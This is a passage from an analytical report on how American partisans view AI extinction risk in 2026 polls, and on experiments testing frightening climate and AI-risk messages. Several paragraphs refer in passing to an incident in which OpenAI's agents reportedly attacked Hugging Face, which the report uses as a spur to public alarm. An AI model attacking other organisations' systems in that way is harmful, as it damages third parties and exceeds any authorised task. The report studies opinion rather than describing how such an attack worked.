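| YouGov, September | Concerned that AI will end humanity | 61% | 44% | 17 |
| Politico, 13–15 September | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 70% | 60% | 10 |
| Politico, 13–15 September | Pause development | 58% | 44% | 14 |
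| YouGov, 18–21 September | AI risks are very serious | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | AI is developing too fast | about 75% | about 50% | over 20 |

"Left" means liberals in the second row, Harris voters in the Politico rows and Democrats elsewhere, and "right" means their opposites.

By contrast, Republicans were more concerned than voters overall in a Fox News poll from earlier in the year. Between 28 February and 2 March, the poll asked 1,004 registered voters whether they were concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans. *Voters expect AI to transform our lives* reports that 52 per cent were extremely or very concerned, rising to 58 per cent of Republicans and 61 per cent of supporters of Trump's MAGA movement. The share among all non-Republicans combined must therefore have been below 52 per cent.

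At almost the same time, a YouGov survey found that 46 per cent of Democrats and 37 per cent of Republicans worried that "a technology" would end the human race. The survey appears to be *Technology and Its Effects* (2026), which covered 2,177 adult citizens. Respondents may have been thinking of nuclear weapons as well as AI, and fear of losing control is different from fear of extinction. A conservative who distrusts powerful institutions might easily fear being ruled by machines without expecting them to kill everyone.

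### Why does the gap depend on the question?

The size of the partisan gap depends partly on where the pollster draws the line between worried and unworried. In the Politico poll, 17 per cent on both the left and the right thought it almost certain that AI could destroy humanity. Adding those who saw a significant risk brings the figures to 43 per cent on the left and 34 per cent on the right, a gap of 9 points. Adding those who saw a moderate risk widens the gap to 11 points, so a writer could use the same poll to show agreement or division.

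Some answers also imply more about policy than others. Hardly anyone wants AI to escape human control, so people who trust companies to prevent it can give the same answer as people who want to ban superintelligence. Similarly, majorities in every group in an earlier Fox News poll preferred careful development to a race with China. Saying that AI is developing too fast comes closer to calling for a slowdown, which Trump opposes, so a Republican who says it is disagreeing with his own president.

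Answers to questions about government depend even more on who is in power. Pew Research Center found that in March 2025, two months after Trump returned to office, 54 per cent of Republicans and 36 per cent of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. Pew's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) describes this as a reversal, since Republicans had once been the more sceptical party. Many people in both parties were probably answering based on their opinion of Trump, and Republicans are unlikely to have gained new faith in regulators.

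"Concerned" is a vague word too. YouGov's 2023 question began "How concerned, if at all, are you", and a commenter on the online post *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it* thought the wording probably biased the answers. Somebody who puts the chance of extinction at 1 per cent could honestly say he was very concerned, because the outcome would be so bad. People are much less likely to accept a flat prediction of extinction. In the poll that ended on 1 June, YouGov asked about Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim, without naming him, that if anybody builds a superintelligence, everyone on Earth will die. 22 per cent agreed and half disagreed.

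Finally, some polls compare liberals with conservatives, while others compare Democrats with Republicans. The first comparison leaves out moderates, and the second counts them as Democrats or Republicans. Because moderates usually hold views between the two sides, a gap by ideology tends to be wider than a gap by party on the same question. The 17-point gap between liberals and conservatives might be smaller between Democrats and Republicans.

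### What politicians have told their supporters

Elite cues matter for AI risk, as they did for climate change, and voters received many in September 2026. Early that month, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a bill to ban the development of artificial superintelligence, and Trump rejected the idea because he wanted America to lead the AI race, according to Blaze News. The bill linked the extinction warning to the best-known socialist in Congress and to a sweeping ban, which could lead some people who dislike the ban to doubt the risk itself.

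On 15 September Sanders and Steve Bannon, a far-right former adviser to Trump, headlined the Pro-Human Assembly, a forum in Washington that Common Dreams reported on the next day. Sanders blamed Congress "under both Democratic and Republican control" for doing nothing. He also called the president's ignorance of the subject "truly embarrassing", which a Trump supporter in the audience would have heard as an ordinary Democratic attack.

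Chris Van Hollen, a Democratic senator, also mixed the two messages when he said in a video that AI "should not be a partisan issue", then accused Trump of giving technology investors a free hand in return for their money. He also criticised Trump for dismissing the dangers as "a hoax", a word Trump has long used about climate change. Van Hollen's account of that remark is second-hand, but Trump has made his position clear elsewhere. The American Conservative's *The Left Is Right About AI* quotes him on "a SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers", for which he singled out Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. The article also cites a report that the White House had circulated a memo portraying Amodei as the founder of an antihuman cult.

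The article's writer, a senior editor at the magazine, disagreed with Trump. He made the "embarrassing confession" that he agreed about AI with Ezra Klein, a liberal New York Times columnist who wants the government to regulate it. He argued that conservatives could no longer dismiss the danger as science fiction because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He disagreed on this with the magazine's executive director and several regular contributors, but agreed with another senior editor, Luke Nicastro. He thought the attack should have alarmed everyone, but the subject had become more partisan instead. The attack had prompted Amodei's essay, and many conservatives had then accused Amodei of seeking rules that would protect his own company.

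His own article illustrates the problem. Before explaining why Klein is right about AI, he spends a long paragraph attacking Klein's views on other subjects, presumably to reassure readers that he is still on their side. If readers need this much reassurance, at least some of them already see the argument as partisan.

Still, Republican voters hear more mixed messages about AI than about climate change. Bannon and Trump disagree in public, and Trump's supporters have not simply adopted his view. The Politico poll took place while Trump was playing down the danger, yet three in five of his voters saw at least a moderate risk. More of them wanted a pause in development than wanted it to continue, by 44 to 40 per cent.

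Neither party has much of a reputation on AI. In a March poll for NBC News, reposted by The Greek Courier (2026), 20 per cent of voters thought Republicans were better at handling AI and 19 per cent chose Democrats. Each party scored lower on AI than on any other issue in the poll. Bill McInturff, a Republican who helped run it, called AI "up for grabs". In late September, about four in ten Americans trusted neither party on AI, according to Boston 25 News, and only about half of each party's supporters thought their own side was better equipped to handle it.

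### Data centres and the midterm elections

The parties took clearer sides over data centres, the large buildings of computers that run AI systems. University of Massachusetts researchers describe their August 2026 survey of 1,000 adults in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). They found that 76 per cent of Democrats, 67 per cent of independents and 52 per cent of Republicans opposed having a data centre built in their community. When they asked people for their reasons, 28 per cent mentioned environmental damage, such as the use of scarce water, and 15 per cent mentioned their quality of life, including noise. People can hold these objections without believing that AI could escape control.

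In the November elections, voters approved 40 of 41 local measures to limit data centres. Democrats who had taken a hard line on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia after long periods of Republican control, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). In the exit poll behind CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), big majorities of voters opposed a data centre in their own community. Democrats had a 21-point advantage on the issue among voters in the most contested places in another exit poll, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). Climate Power, the campaign group that publicised that poll, had an interest in the result.

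The Massachusetts researchers suggest that Republicans' ties to an unpopular industry contributed to their defeat. This may be true, but data centres were probably not the main reason. CBS News (2026) calls the election a referendum on Trump and lists the economy and the cost of living high among voters' complaints. Voters who had already decided to punish Republicans over prices would probably also say they preferred Democrats on data centres.

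A poll taken after the election suggests that the partisan gap doesn't extend to every worry about AI. In Sacred Heart University's survey of voters in Connecticut, New York and New Jersey, more than 75 per cent of Republicans and 69 per cent of Democrats were very or somewhat concerned about misleading political content made with AI (WSHU, *Poll finds voters concerned about AI-altered political content*, 2026). But fake campaign videos and local building projects have little to do with extinction, so these polls can't show whether the gap found in September has widened since.

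### What could have caused the gap?

The warnings themselves are one possible cause of the rise in concern. Amodei's essay appeared on 12 September, the day before Politico's pollsters began polling, and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic was also in the news. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reports that worry was rising in Britain that week too. British voters have no reason to take sides between Trump and Sanders, so this suggests that warnings or incidents can raise concern without American party politics. But the warnings don't explain why concern rose among American liberals and not conservatives, since both groups could read the same news.

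Incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face probably matter, but they also can't explain the whole change, because part of it came before the incidents of 2026. Pew's figures show Republicans becoming less concerned and Democrats more so by June 2025, a year before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The editor at The American Conservative did cite one incident as his reason for taking the danger seriously. In a discussion published by The Argument, an American magazine, analysts said that opinion can shift quickly once a theoretical danger becomes real. They compared AI to abortion, where polls didn't show how much ending the constitutional right would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court ended that right.

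Party cues fit that timing better, because Trump had returned to office five months earlier and was promoting AI. They could also explain the shift on the left, if liberals turned against AI because Trump supported it, much as Republicans had reacted against Al Gore on climate change. But if conservatives were following Trump, the share of them who feared extinction should have fallen, and it barely changed, from 45 per cent in 2023 to 44 per cent in September 2026.

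Dislike of data centres may have spread to AI in general. In an Associated Press poll cited by Common Dreams, the share of Democrats who were highly concerned about AI's effect on the environment rose from about half in 2025 to about two-thirds in September 2026. About four in ten Republicans were that concerned. People who resent AI over their water supply may give gloomier answers to any question about it, including one about extinction. The left-leaning writer at Talking Points Memo disagrees and regards the fear of AI and the opposition to data centres as separate. Researchers could test this by checking whether, within each party, people who oppose data centres are also more afraid of extinction. They would need each person's answers to both questions, rather than party totals from different polls.

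Liberals may also distrust the people who own AI companies, some of whom gave money to Trump. That could make liberals more willing to believe that the companies are reckless. But the heads of those companies also warn about AI risk, so distrust could equally make liberals dismiss their warnings as advertising. In the Politico poll, about half of Americans thought that AI leaders who warned of human extinction believed their own warnings, and 26 per cent thought they were marketing their products.

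Some of the change may have little to do with politics. Young adults, who lean towards the Democrats, have become much more worried about AI, which would raise the liberal figure even if no politician had mentioned the subject. Part of their worry is about jobs. McClain and Park found that the share of adults under 30 who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61 to 73 per cent in two years. The parties differ less about work than about extinction. In a May poll reported by The Washington Times (2026), 40 per cent of Democrats and 32 per cent of Republicans expected AI to harm their careers and wages.

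Polls can't separate these causes, because several of them were at work in the same few weeks and a poll records only their combined effect. Conservative concern, for example, may have held steady because nothing that happened between 2023 and 2026 affected it. Or the incidents may have raised it by 10 points and Trump's remarks lowered it by 11. Either explanation fits the final figure of 44 per cent, but the two have opposite implications for anyone deciding whether to keep giving the warnings. In the second case, the incidents did alarm conservatives, and their concern could rise a lot if the White House changed its tone.

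As in the climate polls, the figures can also shift because people change their political labels, for instance if moderates who already feared AI started calling themselves liberals.

Asking the same question more often would help, because the two YouGov readings on extinction are about three years apart and can't show whether the liberal share rose steadily or jumped in a single month. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026) reports on a survey better suited to this, which put the same core questions to about 1,300 people in February and March 2026 and again in June and July, with results by party. Repeating it after September would show whether the parties moved apart at about the time of the warnings. To learn whether the warnings caused any such shift, researchers would have to show them to a randomly chosen group and not to others.

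## What do frightening climate messages change in experiments?

In randomised experiments, researchers have compared people who saw a frightening climate message with people who saw something neutral. In the largest experiment, a message full of doom made people more willing to share climate information online. It didn't noticeably change their beliefs, and it reduced the effort they put into a task that planted real trees. It also slightly lowered conservatives' support for climate policy without raising liberals' support.

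### How fear is supposed to work

A fear appeal is a message meant to persuade people by describing a threat. The best-known account of why some fear appeals succeed is the extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte published in 1992.

Suppose a poster warns gardeners that tetanus can kill them. A gardener who reads it judges how bad tetanus is and how likely he is to catch it. He walks on if he isn't worried, but otherwise he considers what he could do about it. Witte used the term "efficacy" for the belief that an available action would work and that one can carry it out. If the poster also offers a free vaccination on Tuesday, the gardener has an easy way to remove the danger and comes back for it, a response Witte called danger control.

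If the poster offers no remedy, the gardener is still afraid, so he deals with the fear instead of the danger. He may decide that the poster is exaggerated, or stop thinking about tetanus. Witte called this fear control. *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy*, which reports a trial of fear appeals about alcohol, counts reactance, or resistance to a message that seems controlling, as a form of fear control.

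According to this model, the worst possible climate message would announce that civilisation is going to collapse and leave it at that.

### The evidence from health campaigns

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined the results of five decades of experiments, most of them about health. The 127 research articles covered 248 separate samples and more than 27,000 people. On average, fear appeals improved attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, about 61 per cent of people who saw a fear appeal would score above the comparison group's average, compared with 50 per cent if the appeals had no effect.

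Fear appeals worked better when they included steps people could take. Contrary to Witte's model, they still worked without them, though less strongly. Dolores Albarracín, one of the researchers, said there were "no identifiable circumstances under which they backfire", according to the University of Illinois' *There is something to fear* (2015).

Other researchers disagree. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a decades-old dispute in which some critics hold that fear works only in very rare cases. An average effect can also be positive even if a few messages backfire. *Misinformation lingers in memory* cites an experiment in which pictures of sick children, intended to promote vaccination, strengthened the false belief that vaccines cause autism.

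Changes in attitude also don't guarantee changes in behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and, to a lesser extent, intentions. Only one study measured behaviour, and it found that health workers' material about tetanus led to the same number of vaccinations with or without a fear appeal.

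### Why climate change is a harder case

A tetanus injection protects the person who gets it, whatever other people do. Someone who cuts her emissions by 5 tonnes a year reduces the world's yearly total of roughly 40 billion tonnes by one part in 8 billion. She may be able to make that cut and still doubt, correctly, that it will protect her. A vaccination poster can tell her that her own action will protect her, but an honest climate message has to persuade her that many people acting together would succeed and that enough of them will join in.

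Fear appeals also work better when they recommend a one-time action. Climate campaigners usually ask for longer commitments, such as changing how one travels for years or steadily supporting a policy whose benefits arrive decades later. Unlike most smokers who hear a health warning, many people who hear a climate warning support a political party that opposes the remedy.

There is some evidence that focusing on the individual is a mistake when the problem is shared. The psychologists Spence and Pidgeon tested different ways of presenting climate change and found that people had more positive attitudes to cutting emissions after considering the social aspects of climate change than after considering the personal ones.

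### Early experiments on dire messages

Much of the advice against frightening climate messages goes back to two small experiments by Feinberg and Willer (2011), in *Apocalypse Soon?*. They suspected that dire messages threaten people who believe the world is basically just. If good people and their children will suffer for no reason, the world isn't just, and doubting the warning may be easier than giving up the belief.

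In one experiment described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows*, 97 students at the University of California, Berkeley, answered questions about how just they thought the world was. They then read an article about global warming that ended with either apocalyptic consequences or possible solutions. Among students who strongly believed in a just world, the apocalyptic ending increased scepticism and the hopeful one reduced it. Students with a weak belief in a just world did not show this pattern.

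The other experiment tried to change people's belief in a just world. Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism* reports that 45 people recruited online unscrambled sentences. Half of them got sentences saying that justice prevails, and the rest got sentences saying that it often doesn't. They all also watched a video in which warming put innocent children in danger. Those whose sentences said that justice prevails were more sceptical about climate change afterwards and less willing to change their lifestyles.

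The idea is plausible, but the samples were far too small to establish it. Suppose the true difference between the groups in the second experiment was 0.29 standard deviations, the average effect of fear appeals in the health research. With 22 or 23 people in each group, researchers would detect it only about one time in six, when chance inflated the observed difference to at least about 0.6, twice the true size. Clear effects found in small experiments are therefore often overestimates.

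Feinberg and Willer accepted this criticism of their own experiments. With two colleagues, they published a plan for new tests on 6,860 people, *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change* (Willer, Abeles and colleagues, 2021). In it, they describe the original experiments as underpowered, meaning too small to detect the effects being studied, and note that public opinion had changed since. The plan contains no results, so it gives reason to doubt the 2011 finding but doesn't refute it. Neither original experiment measured behaviour that requires sacrifice. Both sorted people by their belief in a just world, so they don't show whether left and right respond differently.

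*Fear Won't Do It* (O'Neill and Nicholson-Cole, 2009), another influential paper from those years with more than 1,200 academic citations, examined how people respond to pictures and symbols of climate change. Frightening images attracted attention but were generally poor at making people feel personally engaged. Images connected with everyday life were more engaging. The paper's title is stronger than its evidence, which is mainly about how people felt towards the images. It doesn't show that fear fails to change what people do, or that it divides them politically.

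### A test in 63 countries

*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 59,440 people in 63 countries, run between July 2022 and July 2023. It had more than 400 times as many participants as Feinberg and Willer's two experiments combined. The researchers asked colleagues around the world to propose messages and chose 11. Each participant saw one of these messages or a passage from *Great Expectations*.

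One of the 11 was a deliberately frightening text, modelled on the way journalists and campaigners often write. It told readers who worried about polar bears and rising seas that they were "barely scratching the surface of what terrors are possible". The researchers then measured four outcomes.

- Belief was agreement, from 0 to 100, with four statements, such as that climate change poses a serious threat to humanity.
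- Policy support was agreement with nine measures, including carbon taxes and more public transport.
- Sharing was willingness to post a fact about meat, dairy and emissions on social media.
- Effort was the number of pages, up to eight, that people completed in a dull task of picking out numbers. The researchers paid for one real tree per page.

The table compares the doom message with the best of the 11 on each outcome. The average effects come from Vlasceanu and colleagues. The last column gives separate results for liberals and conservatives from *The differential impact of climate interventions along the political divide* (Berkebile-Weinberg, Goldwert and colleagues, 2024), a second analysis of the same experiment.

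| Outcome | Best message and its average effect | Effect of the doom message |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Belief | Recent disasters near home, +2.3 points | No clear change among liberals or conservatives |
| Policy support | Writing a letter to a child of today to read as an adult, +2.6 points | No clear change among liberals, a fall among conservatives |
| Sharing | The doom message, +12.1% | +12.1% |
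| Trees planted | None beat the Dickens passage | Fewer trees among liberals and conservatives |

Researchers would conclude that doom is the best way to talk about the climate if they measured only sharing, but that it does harm if they measured only tree planting. This probably explains some of the long argument about fear, since each side could cite a real effect on a different outcome.

Sharing takes very little effort, and the researchers recorded only whether people said they would share the fact, not whether their friends saw it. They also excluded the third of participants who didn't use social media. Still, the doom message made people more willing to share, even those who mostly didn't believe in climate change. So frightening messages may spread further than calm ones, including to the people they are most likely to put off.

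### Did fear make people give up?

Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest fear control as one possible explanation for the fall in tree planting: people read about frightening prospects and decided that planting a few trees was pointless. Another possibility is that participants ran out of patience. The messages that reduced tree planting were also the ones that took longest to get through, and the tree task came at the end of a 15-minute survey. The comparison group had to spend only 10 seconds reading Dickens, while a message could take up to five minutes on average.

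When the researchers adjusted for the time people spent, five of the other messages appeared to increase tree planting, but the doom message did not. Some messages still appeared to reduce it. The adjustment is rough because people chose how long to spend, and slow readers may differ from skimmers in other ways. A better design would give the comparison group a boring text of the same length.

Half of all participants completed all eight pages, so no message could have made them do more. That limit may have hidden some gains, but it can't explain a drop in the number of pages completed.

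The result is also hard to reconcile with Witte's model. The researchers told all participants that planting trees was one of the best ways to fight climate change, then gave them an easy way to do it. If frightened people act when they are offered a remedy, those who had read the doom message should have planted more trees than those who had read Dickens. Perhaps they reasonably doubted that eight trees could do much against the threats they had just read about.

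Some of the messages that did well were frightening too. The one about disasters near home asked people to imagine them happening to their families. Another warned of "super hurricanes" and "gigantic wildfires" and said the world could warm by up to 6.5°C by 2100, far more than governments' current policies imply. It then asked participants to write themselves a letter from the year 2030 about what they should have done. This message raised belief and policy support among both conservatives and liberals. A message about successful campaigns, such as the one that protected the ozone layer, had the same effects and was much less frightening.

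So frightening content doesn't always put conservatives off, and it may matter whether a message also discusses what people can do. But the messages differed in many other ways, so the experiment can't prove that this discussion made the difference. And among conservatives, the letter from 2030 and the message about successful campaigns both reduced tree planting.

### Backlash and unequal persuasion

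A message can widen the gap between left and right in support for a climate law without turning anyone against the law. Suppose the two groups are the same size, and 70 per cent of the left and 40 per cent of the right support the law. Here are three ways a message could widen the gap from 30 points to 40.

| What happens | Left | Right | Gap | Overall support |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the message | 70% | 40% | 30 points | 55% |
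| The sides move in opposite directions | 75% | 35% | 40 points | 55% |
| Both sides move towards support, the left more | 82% | 42% | 40 points | 62% |
| Only the right moves, away from support | 70% | 30% | 40 points | 50% |

In unequal persuasion, both sides move towards support but by different amounts, and overall support for the law rises by 7 points. In a backlash, only the right moves, away from support, and overall support falls by 5 points. Researchers often report the interaction, which is the difference between a message's effects on two groups. It is 10 points in all three cases, so researchers can't identify a backlash from the interaction alone. They also need to compare each group with people on the same side who didn't see the message.

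Berkebile-Weinberg and colleagues made that comparison for 51,224 of the participants, in 60 countries. They counted people to the left of their country's middle participant as liberal and people to the right as conservative. The doom message came closest to the last row of the table, with conservatives' policy support falling and liberals' not clearly changing. Without a message, liberals' support was about 3.4 points higher than conservatives', and the doom message widened this gap by about 1.7 points.

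If the result holds up, this is a real but small backlash, and the evidence for it is fairly weak. The margin of error on the 1.7 points runs from almost zero to 3.3. The researchers tested whether each of 11 messages affected policy support differently on the left and right, and found a difference for only this one. Even if no message affected the two sides differently, there would be a roughly 40 per cent chance that at least one of the 11 would pass the usual statistical test.

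Vlasceanu and colleagues also found that the doom message reduced policy support among people whose belief in climate change was low or moderate. This result is consistent with the same pattern, but it isn't independent confirmation because most of the participants were the same. The researchers also had to estimate participants' initial belief because nobody had asked about it beforehand.

The researchers found no evidence that any of the messages affected liberals' and conservatives' beliefs differently. Both groups did less tree planting after the doom message. Neither result looks like the two groups moving in opposite directions.

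### Do "crisis" and "emergency" make a difference?

Some campaigners and newspapers prefer "climate crisis" or "climate emergency" to "climate change", and critics think such words put people off. Geiger and colleagues (2024) tested a similar claim on 10,527 people in 27 countries. Some participants read that scientists overwhelmingly agree that people are changing the climate. Others read the same message plus a statement that scientists agree climate change is a crisis.

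The plain message corrected many people's idea of how much scientists agree. It slightly raised belief in climate change, but not support for public action. Adding the word "crisis" made the message neither more nor less effective. Both versions worked somewhat better on right-leaning people, probably because more of them had underestimated the agreement among scientists. The researchers didn't test whether the messages led people to make personal sacrifices.

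The 63-country experiment included a similar test of "emergency". One message gave the percentage of people in the reader's country who agreed that climate change is a global emergency, which was 65 per cent in the United States. On average, the message had no effect on belief, policy support or sharing, and people who saw it planted fewer trees.

Changes within single countries were larger. Belief rose by 5 per cent in the United States and Denmark, and fell by 7 per cent in Romania and 5 per cent in India. But only 411 Romanians took part, divided among 12 groups, so about 34 would have seen this message. With so few people, a fall of 7 per cent could easily be chance.

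Neither experiment tests the effect of the word "crisis" alone. Telling people that scientists or neighbours see a crisis is different from using the word in a headline. A stricter test would give two groups the same article with only that word changed. Still, these results don't suggest that the wording matters nearly as much as people on either side of the argument suppose.

### The newer American experiments

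American researchers have since run two large comparisons of climate messages. In *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) tested the ten messages that other researchers had cited most often. The journal accepted their plan before they collected the data, so publication did not depend on whether the results were exciting. The team included Feinberg and Willer.

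Before the main experiment, the team tried to replicate earlier findings about three well-known kinds of message with 3,216 people, and found limited evidence that the messages were persuasive. In the main experiment, with 13,544 Americans, six of the ten messages changed several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points. No message increased donations to environmental causes.

The messages moved Republicans and Democrats by similar amounts. This is surprising because several of the theories behind the messages predict that a message designed for one party's supporters should work much better on them, as free-market remedies did with Republicans in the experiments on solution aversion. The parties could still disagree about the climate despite responding similarly to the messages.

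Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues (2026), in *A megastudy of behavioral interventions*, tested 17 messages meant to get people to campaign for climate action rather than change their own habits. They measured public, political and financial advocacy among 31,324 Americans. The most consistently effective message was that acting together works and taking part feels good. It raised advocacy by up to 10 percentage points and also worked best among Democrats.

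This is the most encouraging result for Witte's emphasis on efficacy, and it fits the argument that a collective problem needs a collective remedy. But it doesn't test her whole model, which would require comparing messages with threat alone, efficacy alone, both, and neither. The message also combined efficacy with the pleasure of taking part, so people may have responded to either.

Giving people something to do isn't enough if the advice is too personal. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (Sinclair et al., 2025) found that telling people the size of their own carbon footprint did not change their behaviour, although environmental agencies widely recommend this method.

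Experts are not very good at predicting these effects. Vlasceanu and colleagues mention a linked study in which academics and members of the public predicted the American results of the 63-country experiment. The academics did better than the public on belief and policy support, but neither group could predict what people would do. Confident claims that fear paralyses people, or that it moves them to act, are therefore probably too confident.

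### One message on one day

In nearly all of these comparisons, people saw one message for a few minutes and answered questions straight afterwards, so the effects may have faded by the following week. But people outside an experiment hear such messages for years, and small effects could build up. Most people surely get used to the messages, so later ones would have less effect than the first. If they all had the same effect, thirty doom messages that each widened the gap by 1.7 points would widen it by about 51 points in total, roughly the size of the American partisan gap on climate change.

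Participants also had to read the message. Outside an experiment, a conservative who dislikes climate warnings can avoid them, so he may never see one that would have annoyed or persuaded him. Those he does see often come with a cue from his own side to reject them. The doom message in the 63-country experiment had no party's name on it, which makes it a cleaner test of the wording but a poor model of American politics.

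Vlasceanu and colleagues excluded about 29 per cent of the people who finished the survey, mostly because they failed attention checks or couldn't complete a trial of the tree task. Those who remained were more careful readers than the general public, so people who read less carefully may respond differently, or not at all.

Finally, planting trees and giving to charity are private acts, and they are weak evidence of whether a frightened person will vote differently or join a protest. A message could help start a movement without producing a single donation, if it strongly affected one reader in ten thousand. An experiment that compares averages would almost certainly not detect such a rare effect.

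## Do extinction warnings about AI change opinion or distract from other problems?

Extinction warnings about AI can raise people's estimates of the danger, at least while they are answering a survey. Few randomised experiments have tested whether the warnings also change what people want governments to do. The best experiments so far give little support to the common criticism that such warnings make people forget the harm AI already does. They don't show whether legislators and journalists spend time on extinction that they would have spent on something else.

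### An evening at Harvard

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, compared an audience's anonymous answers to the same questions before and after an event at Harvard University on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a 13-minute talk about the book. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that chatbots trained on human writing may be better able to understand human values. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

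About 180 people attended the event, and the researchers could match answers from before and after it for 89 of them. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded rose from 50 to 70 per cent. The share who agreed with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 93 to 96 per cent.

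The 20-point rise in the median overstates how persuasive the evening was. People chose from seven ranges, and the researchers counted each range as its midpoint. The median moved from the 40–60 per cent range to the next one up, which counts as a 20-point rise even if only a few people moved up a range. The average rose by 6 points, and 61 per cent of people gave the same answer both times. The rise from 93 to 96 per cent amounts to about two people, although the share who agreed strongly rose more, from 73 to 85 per cent.

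Newcomers to the subject moved most.

| How much they had heard before | People | Estimate rose | Estimate fell | Average change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The last row describes only two experts who changed their minds, so it is very weak evidence. The researchers also waited until after the event to ask people how much they had known before it, and an hour of argument may have changed how much they thought they had known.

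People who attend an evening talk with that title aren't typical of the public. Before Soares spoke, 93 per cent of the audience agreed with the sentence, compared with 70 per cent of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Even the newcomers had chosen to come, so the event can't show how an ordinary voter would respond to the same arguments.

There was also no control group. Some people may have raised their estimates because the crowd was sympathetic, or because they guessed what the organisers hoped to find. About half the audience didn't provide matched before-and-after answers, and if unconvinced people left early, the results would miss them. Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of these limits. A better test would recruit more applicants than the hall could hold, choose who attends by lottery, and question both those admitted and those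 turned away again a month later.

### What controlled tests have found

In an experiment with 1,200 Americans, researchers compared fearful, hopeful and mixed appeals about catastrophic risk from AI with a control condition. The fearful appeal raised people's sense of the danger most. All three raised support for regulation, and the hopeful one raised it most, partly because it made people more confident that regulation would work. This fits the idea that people respond better to a threat when they think something can be done about it. But the fearful appeal had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause in AI development, so the best tone may depend on what a campaigner is asking for.

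A larger trial, run by the research group Social Change Lab in March 2026, compared warnings about different AI harms. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay for people who work on AI safety, reports that 3,467 British adults read about these harms and then said how willing they were to act. Human extinction mobilised them least, scoring 14 out of 100. This is a reason to lead with another harm, but it doesn't show that reading about extinction made anyone less willing to act than reading nothing.

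The same caution applies to *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), which tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Participants saw sets of four and chose the most and least compelling message in each. Of six themes, jobs did best, followed by children, and extinction came last. The researchers, who want to mobilise the public, suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and pay more attention to dangers they can connect with their own lives.

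This method ranks messages but doesn't measure whether any of them changes people's minds. If six messages raised support for a law by 10, 9, 8, 7, 6 and 5 points, the last would lose nearly every comparison but still be worth using. The climate experiments also suggest that people are poor judges of what will persuade them.

Reading arguments about AI risk on a screen may change opinion very little. The research project AI Impacts showed such arguments to about 570 people. Without counterarguments, their estimates of existential risk rose by 1.3 per cent on average. With counterarguments, more people lowered their estimate than raised it. These findings come from PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*, a machine-written summary that needs checking against the original.

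The effects are much larger when people report their own change of mind. Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, had people read material on catastrophic risk for about three minutes. Afterwards, 79 per cent said they were more concerned and 80 per cent said they were more supportive of federal regulation. But people can easily say yes out of politeness when asked whether a warning they have just read worried them.

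### Conservatives, liberals and a real incident

There is even less good evidence on how the two sides respond. Trippenbach and colleagues found that extinction ranked last or second to last in most groups, while messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the consultancy Engagious, covers focus groups held in July and August 2026 with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Participants turned a dial as they listened to a script to show how they felt about each line. In July, they heard that they should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

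In August the consultants used an account of the attack on Hugging Face, which most participants had never heard of, in place of the three executives. Many were horrified, and a danger that had sounded speculative in July now seemed real to them. Conservatives grudgingly accepted regulation and preferred specific measures, such as mandatory incident reporting, to "more regulation" in general. Some liberals doubted that companies would obey the rules.

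This suggests that an example can persuade people who distrust the messenger. The evidence is weak, though, because the consultants changed several things at once. In the August script, they also acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction and dropped a claim that AI makes people dumber. In a randomised test, one group could see the executives' warnings and another the attack, with everything else the same.

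In July, participants supported the proposed rules whether or not they feared a catastrophe. If that is true of the wider public, campaigners may not need to persuade people that AI could cause extinction to gain their support for safety rules.

### The distraction charge

Many critics think extinction warnings do harm even if they persuade people. In a June 2023 editorial, a few weeks after the extinction statement, the editors of the science journal Nature told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". They also wrote that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive", as quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, an article that disputes the editorial. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, said that dwelling on existential threats "only takes the focus away from things that are really important right now".

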